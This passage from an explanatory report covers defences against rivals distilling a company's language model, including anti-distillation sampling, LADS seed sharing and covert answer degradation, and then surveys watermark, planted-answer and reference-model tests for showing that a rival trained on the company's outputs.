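Here $q(v)$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, and $\nabla$ means the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. If $h(v)$ is positive, the two directions partly agree, so learning to write $v$ also increases the error. The company then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

$$p(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda h(v)},$$

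where $p(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives two acceptable words probabilities of 60% and 40%, with harm scores of −1 and 1. If $\tau$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new values are $0.6e^{-0.5} \approx 0.36$ and $0.4e^{0.5} \approx 0.66$. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 36% and 64%, so the second word is now more likely. A higher $\lambda$ disrupts the student's training more but also gives customers more words to which the teacher originally gave lower probabilities. The protection also depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real student.

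Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this method and two others. DOGe adjusts the teacher's final layer to make its answers less useful for training. Trace rewriting has a language model rewrite each complete answer before the customer receives it. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and each copier sent 1,000 queries to train a Qwen2.5-7B student. The scores are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

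| How the copier worked | No defence | Anti-distillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on answers to collected questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Trained on answers to generated questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Trained to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The biggest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, when anti-distillation sampling was used against a copier that generated its own questions. Some student models scored slightly higher with a defence in place. Trace rewriting lowered all three scores, but by less than one point each.

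The table has no score for the untrained student, so these small effects don't prove that the defences are useless. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested copying without defences on a different pair of models. A student trained directly on the answers scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. A hundred times as much data made no real difference, so the student probably gained little from the teacher on these tests. A better test would use a student that clearly improves, such as one learning to reason from full traces. It would also measure how good the altered answers are for an honest customer, which this benchmark doesn't do.

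### Planting useless or false knowledge

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tried to make copiers waste their queries on true but useless facts. For a medical model, these might be about abandoned theories such as the four humours. The researchers kept a topic only if training on it changed a test model's score by no more than 0.02. They built collections of 1,500 topics, each linked to three others.

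The system gives each query a suspicion score that starts at 0.20. It adds 0.15 if the query is long, up to 0.15 for words such as "define" or "explain", and up to 0.35 as the session continues. Once the score passes 0.60, the system's answers include a sentence that mentions one of the useless topics. If a copier's software picks each question from the previous answer, it may ask about that topic, and then about the topics linked to it.

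Dai and Dong tested this with GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. With the defence, the student agreed with the teacher 6.2% less often on average across medicine, finance and law. The effect is modest and depends on the copier following suggestions in the answers. A copier with a fixed list of questions would collect only a few irrelevant sentences.

The researchers report no loss of accuracy for honest users, but their suspicion score could easily flag these users. A medical student who asks long questions containing "explain" could start at 0.50 and reach the threshold just by continuing to study. The added sentence might then present an obsolete theory as a complementary view of the illness. That would be misleading medical advice even if every fact about the theory were correct.

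Planting false answers seems to be a worse defence. In Jiang's tests, giving wrong answers to 30% of questions lowered the student's maths score by about one point and the customers' score by 18 points. A copier can also check maths and code answers automatically and discard the wrong ones, which Jiang's simple copier didn't do.

### Making extra accounts less useful

Most of these defences make at least some answers worse. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that preserves the quality of each customer's answers but makes having many accounts less useful.

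A language model uses random numbers to choose between likely tokens, and normally draws fresh ones for every request. In the proposed system, which the researchers call LADS, the company sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. It then calculates the starting value, or seed, for the random numbers from the group $i$ and the account's count $a_i$:

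$$\text{seed} = S(i, a_i)$$

The secret function $S$ gives a different seed for every combination, so one account's first and second questions about fractions get different random numbers, as usual. But the first questions about fractions from two different accounts get the same random numbers. If those questions are similar, the answers will probably be similar too.

A copier with 50 accounts collects many near-duplicate answers, while an honest customer with one account sees nothing unusual. In the simplest case, all 50 accounts would ask the same 20,000 questions in the same order, and the copier would collect one million answers but only 20,000 different ones. Diao and colleagues show that their bound on the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{20{,}000}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, which makes the bound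 about seven times as large.

They tested LADS with a large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher:

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| School maths (GSM8K), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Competition maths (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
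| Competition maths (MATH), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Programming (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

This is better evidence than the tests of the other defences because the table includes the students' results before training, which makes it clear that they learned from the teacher. LADS removed between a fifth and just under half of their gains, so copying was still worthwhile.

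The test conditions favoured LADS. The copier asked every question in ten wordings, and similar questions shared a seed 70% of the time. A real copier might ask more varied questions and collect fewer duplicates. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS may work less well against someone trying to copy a model's general ability, because that person's questions would fall into many more groups.

In a separate test with image models, the defence's effect depended heavily on how closely the accounts' random numbers matched. Without the defence, the student's images scored 8.5 on a common measure of distance from real images. The score rose only to 9.2 at the 70% setting, but to 29.8 when the numbers matched completely.

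LADS also doesn't need to identify copiers, so a company could apply it to every user without falsely accusing anyone. Diao and colleagues identify one legitimate use that it would affect, which is a large academic evaluation that deliberately uses many accounts to ask equivalent questions. The evaluation would get less varied answers than it should, so they recommend giving such projects approved access without shared seeds.

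### What Anthropic and the agencies recommend

In February, Anthropic described four kinds of response: detecting suspicious traffic, sharing signals with others, checking identities and making outputs less useful for distillation. It said it was developing ways to do the last without worsening the service for legitimate customers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is a far larger effect than any in the academic tests, but it measures the amount of data and not how well the resulting students perform. The difference matters because the campaigns were so large. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, and on Nathan Lambert's lower assumption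 of 10,000 tokens each, that comes to

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 15 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

Epoch AI's estimate for distilling DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 4 billion. The remaining data could therefore still be useful if its quality had not dropped. But a copier would have much less choice about what to keep, and each useful example would probably cost more to collect.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate steps: detecting unusual prompts, accounts and networks; comparing signals across companies; and "subtly alter[ing] responses" when a company suspects malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less from them. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to alter responses without telling the user when they are highly confident a request is malicious.

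Secretly altering a copier's answers has an advantage over banning its account, because a ban alerts the copier that it needs another one. In September, Anthropic said that Alibaba had quickly switched to a new pool of accounts after losing nearly 5,000. A copier that doesn't notice altered answers may keep paying for bad data and train a model on it. But the agencies say that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems that check answer quality and detect such defences. Altered answers are most likely to get past those systems on subjects where software can't easily check an answer, such as medicine, law or business advice. Honest customers would also find mistakes hardest to notice on those subjects.

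### What mistakes would cost honest users and researchers

If the company in the base-rate example secretly altered answers for all 11,900 flagged accounts, about 10,000 honest customers would get worse answers. A customer that loses its account knows something is wrong and can complain, but a hospital or software firm that gets subtly worse advice may not find out until it has acted on the advice.

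Requiring more confidence before flagging an account would reduce the number of honest customers flagged. Suppose a stricter setting caught half the copiers and wrongly flagged only one honest account in 100,000. It would flag 1,000 copiers and about 100 honest customers, so 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers. The other 1,000 copiers would keep copying undetected, and the 100 honest customers still wouldn't know they were getting altered answers.

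Researchers are more likely than most customers to be mistaken for copiers. Someone testing how well a model knows medicine may open a new account, send thousands of similar medical questions and ask for an explanation of each answer. Anthropic lists high volume in a narrow area and repetitive requests as signs of distillation, and it looks for attempts to draw out reasoning. If the company secretly altered its answers, the researcher would publish results for a model that other customers don't use. A safety researcher might report faults that the company had added on purpose, or miss faults that the changes had hidden.

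Registering researchers for approved access would help, as Diao and colleagues propose for LADS. But researchers who have to identify themselves can't check whether a company treats ordinary customers differently, and a company could refuse access to its critics. Independent auditors could instead examine a sample of flagged accounts, including some that received altered answers.

Published evidence gives little support for secretly altering answers. In Jiang's tests, planting wrong answers hurt customers much more than the student model, and the more careful methods that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested had small and inconsistent effects. When a company isn't sure about an account, it would do better to ask for identification, slow the traffic or temporarily withhold detailed reasoning, and to tell the customer it is doing so. An honest customer can then challenge the measure, and the company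 can reverse it if it made a mistake.

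## How can a company show that a rival's model was trained on its outputs?

A company's logs can show that a rival collected its model's answers, but not what the rival did with them. To prove that the rival trained on them, the company needs the rival's own records or some trace of the answers in the rival's model. Xu, Robey and colleagues noted in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) that companies accusing one another of distillation lack statistically sound ways to prove it. Researchers have proposed several methods, and some work much better if the company has kept good logs.

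### What logs add

If the company's logs include full answers as well as account details, it can test whether the rival's model assigns unusually high probability to those exact texts, a form of membership inference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that this works only if the company knows which texts the rival trained on and can see the probabilities the rival's model gives each token. If the rival buys access through resellers, the company can't tell which texts it trained on, because the rival's answers are mixed in with those of other customers.

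### The watermark test, step by step

A watermark avoids this problem because the company doesn't need to know which answers the rival used. The best-known kind comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. This is how a company could use it to test a rival's model:

1. The company chooses a secret key. Before its own model picks each token, software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
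2. The software adds a small bonus to the logit of every green token. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 1 raises the green word's chance from 50% to about 73%.
3. The rival trains on the answers, and its student model picks up some of the same preferences.
4. The company gets the student to write new text, discards repeated sequences, and uses the key to count the green tokens.

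Without the watermark, about half the tokens should be green. Suppose the company checks 10,000 tokens and 5,200 are green. The score is the excess divided by the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation:

$$z = \frac{5{,}200 - 5{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{200}{50} = 4$$

A score of 4 or more happens by luck about 3 times in 100,000. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, which gives about 3 in 10,000. Each figure is a p-value, which is the chance that a model unconnected with the key would score this high, not the chance that the rival is innocent.

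### What the score assumes

The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, but language models repeat themselves. Suppose a text without a watermark has 10,000 tokens, 300 of which come from one repeated phrase that is all green, and the rest divide evenly. The green count is then 5,150 and the score is 3. A model can also copy green sequences from the company's prompt. Sander and colleagues tested models through an API and counted each repeated sequence only once. Models that had not been trained on watermarked text still got average p-values below $10^{-30}$, because the prompts contained watermarked text. Skipping tokens that followed a sequence already in the prompt raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a model not trained on watermarked text.

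Even a careful watermark test needs controls. In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained one student model on watermarked answers and another on ordinary answers from the same teacher. With one method of copying, both students got p-values of about 2.6 in 100 million, so something other than the watermark must have produced the result. A company could guard against this by testing the suspect model with many keys the company never used, and by testing older models that can't have seen the watermark. If these controls often score as high as the real key does on the suspect model, the result is weak evidence of copying.

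Repeated testing also produces false matches. If a company runs 1,000 tests on innocent models, counting every combination of model, key and set of prompts, the chance that at least one scores 4 or more is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00003)^{1{,}000} \approx 3\%.$$

The usual correction for running several tests is to multiply the p-value by the number run, so a court would need to know about every test, including those that found no match.

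### Do students inherit the watermark?

Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a watermark in one model's outputs can be detected in a second model trained on them. They trained Llama-1 on about 100,000 instructions and answers written by Llama-2, and varied the share that carried a watermark. With access to Llama-1's weights, they could detect the watermark with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text carried it. With only API access, they needed about 10%. If they knew which answers Llama-1 had trained on, 1% was enough even through an API.

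Later training weakens the signal. After a second round of training on human-written text, the average p-value in one test rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models could learn a watermark but lose it after further training on ordinary text.

Paraphrasing the answers before training also weakens the watermark. If paraphrasing cut the excess in the earlier example from 200 green tokens to 100, the score would fall to 2, and a score that high occurs by chance about 2% of the time. The company would need 40,000 tokens instead of 10,000 to get back to 4. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary paraphrasing sometimes made the watermark undetectable but also lowered one student model's conversation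 scores by 15–32%. A more targeted method removed the watermark with little loss of quality.

A student model with several teachers is harder to trace. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on answers from two teachers with different watermarks, the p-value for one watermark, Google's SynthID-Text, rose from about 1 in 15 billion to 1 in 290. Adding teachers left the student's performance about the same, so a rival that uses several may weaken the evidence without trying to. American agencies say Chinese developers have collected answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

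A student model learns a watermark best when the green list depends on only one or two previous tokens, because the same short sequences recur often in its training data. When the list depended on longer sequences, Pan and colleagues found no reliable trace of the watermark even in a million tokens.

Xu and colleagues try to make the watermark easier to inherit. Their method gives the largest bonus to green words that a stand-in for the student already considers likely. The adjustment to each word $v$ is proportional to

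$$q(v)\,\big(g(v) - L\big),$$

where $q(v)$ is the stand-in's probability for the word, $g(v)$ is 1 for a green word and 0 for a red one, and $L$ is the total probability of all the green words. Suppose two green words have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and a red word has 50%. Then $L$ is 0.5, and the adjustments are 0.20, 0.05 and −0.25. An ordinary watermark would give both green words the same bonus. In a test on school mathematics, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 with no loss in the teacher's accuracy. That is an improvement, but a company that tested 100 innocent models would expect about one result that good by luck.

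Liu, Zhao and colleagues then tested three watermarks, including this one, against three ways of copying, and none gave consistent evidence. The new method detected nothing in two of the three students. The test was hard because each student trained on only 1,000 answers. The test also used a four-token setting for the watermark that Sander and colleagues had studied, and earlier work had found that students barely learn that watermark at that length.

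Reasoning traces may be a better place for a watermark. ReasMark (Lv and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to identify the source of a model's reasoning after distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes adding a signature while rewriting the trace, and reports reliable detection with essentially no false alarms. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark tested neither watermark, so it is unclear how well they would survive other methods of copying. But a watermark found only in hidden reasoning would be especially good evidence, because no customer should have received that text.

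A watermark in ordinary answers has more innocent explanations. Customers post answers online, and a developer may collect them when scraping the web or train on the outputs of another model that learned from them. Someone could also forge the watermark. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to make one model write text with another model's watermark. A model trained on such text could appear to have copied a model it never learned from.

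### Planted answers and false claims

A company can also look for answers that another model would be very unlikely to produce independently. In the *Compulife* case, an expert identified copied insurance quotes by the digital watermarks in them. Suppose an AI company has its model use a particular three-digit number in its examples for each of 20 unusual tasks. If an unrelated model picked its own numbers at random, it would have about a one in a million chance of matching three or more:

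$$\binom{20}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^3 \approx 0.000001$$

The company has to draw the numbers at random, because a model that wasn't trained on its outputs might also produce a number like 123. If it gives each account a different set, a match would also show which account supplied the training data. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the rival didn't use the outputs, because a student model probably wouldn't memorize a number that appeared once among millions of training examples.

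A dishonest company can choose test questions that make an independently trained model look copied. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied tests for stolen image-recognition models. In many of these tests, the owner trains its model to give wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. The researchers instead altered pictures so that models in general would mislabel them in the same way. They could then use the tests to falsely claim models that other people had trained independently, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three other methods.

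A sealed, dated copy of the questions doesn't solve this problem, because the accuser can prepare the misleading pictures before the other model exists. The threshold for a match matters too. If a judge sets it just above the highest score in a small sample of independent models, another innocent model may score above it. If the judge sets it at the level of known copies, a thief can alter a stolen model slightly so that it scores below the threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think a threshold between the two is most sensible, but their false claims succeeded in realistic settings. It would be safer for a neutral expert to choose the planted answers at random and test the questions on models that can't be copies.

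### Similar answers and style

Two models can give similar answers because they learned from the same websites or because a question has only one good answer. Similar answers can also exaggerate how much a student model (one trained on another model's outputs) learned from the other model. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that answers can agree in meaning while the models behave differently.

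Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get better results by comparing the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how predictable each version finds a possible teacher's answers, using a loss that is lower for more predictable text. The teacher's score is

$$\text{earlier model's loss} - \text{later model's loss}.$$

Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 from the earlier model to the later one, and the loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.3 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's. The later model's loss is still lower on B's answers, but perhaps only because they are written more simply.

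The researchers tested this on 19 students they had trained themselves. The table shows how often each method picked the right teacher from four candidates:

| Method | Teacher was Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher was Qwen3-8B | Teacher was GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Similarity in meaning | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Predictability to the student alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Change since the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

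Each student trained on one teacher's answers as its final step, which is much simpler than how a large developer builds a model. The method also needs token probabilities and an earlier version of the student that hadn't already learned from the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues applied it to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1. They also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many special Unicode characters, and that students trained on their answers do too.

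Another test, DuFFin, compares models' answers to 508 questions. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, it ranked a real student above a supposedly unrelated model in only two of 12 comparisons. Its highest score went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't a student but came from the same developer and model family as the teacher, so models can evidently resemble each other for reasons other than copying.

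### When a model gives a rival's name

A model that says "I am ChatGPT" may have trained on ChatGPT's answers, but it may also have learned the phrase from the many web pages where chatbots introduce themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models misstated their identity. It also lists earlier cases, including one in which Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, said it was Baidu's Wenxin. When Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had made it, iFlytek blamed training data that many developers share.

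Li and colleagues attribute the mistakes to hallucination rather than copying, because the confused models' answers differed greatly from those of the models they named. This shows that they weren't the same models under new names, but they could still have been trained on some of the other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues found 11 misidentified models in 2026, and the developer most often wrongly named was OpenAI. That fits either explanation, because ChatGPT's text is so common online.

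Suppose half of copied models misname themselves and a quarter of other models do too. A wrong name would then double the odds of copying, so a 10% probability would rise to about 18%. A correct name is also weak evidence against copying, since a developer can easily train a copied model to use its own name.

### The defence that outputs served only for evaluation

When Elon Musk testified about xAI's use of OpenAI's models, he called it "standard practice" to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Beck Reed Riden describes how an accused company could similarly defend itself by saying it collected the answers only to check its own model.

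Logs can make a rival's claim that it was only benchmarking the model more or less believable. A company running a benchmark usually puts the same fixed questions to each new version, while one distilling a model needs new questions. A few thousand queries could serve either purpose, but a benchmark would hardly need the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

Using one model to evaluate answers can be part of training another. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which the grades change the student's weights. A rival might also use another model's scores to decide which training examples to keep. Watermark tests would probably miss both uses, because a bare score contains almost no text to carry a watermark. A court would therefore have to ask whether the outputs influenced training, even if the rival called the work evaluation.

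In a lawsuit, the company could seek evidence through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant records. The best evidence would trace a file of answers from collection to a particular training run. Storage records would show who copied the file, processing code would show whether anyone cleaned or rewrote the answers, and the run's settings would list the data it used. An expert could also search the rival's training data for answers recorded in the company's logs. Records showing that the rival's software calculated benchmark scores and never sent the answers or grades to a training run would support the defence.

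Discovery could also make the technical tests stronger. With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues could detect a smaller share of watermarked text in its training data. With saved versions from before and after the disputed training, an expert could use Rawat and colleagues' comparison. But Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI before either side had to produce evidence of use, so a company may need convincing results from outside tests to reach discovery.

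If the rival publishes its weights, as several of the accused Chinese developers do, the company can run the stronger watermark test without a court's help, but only if its answers carried a watermark when the rival collected them.
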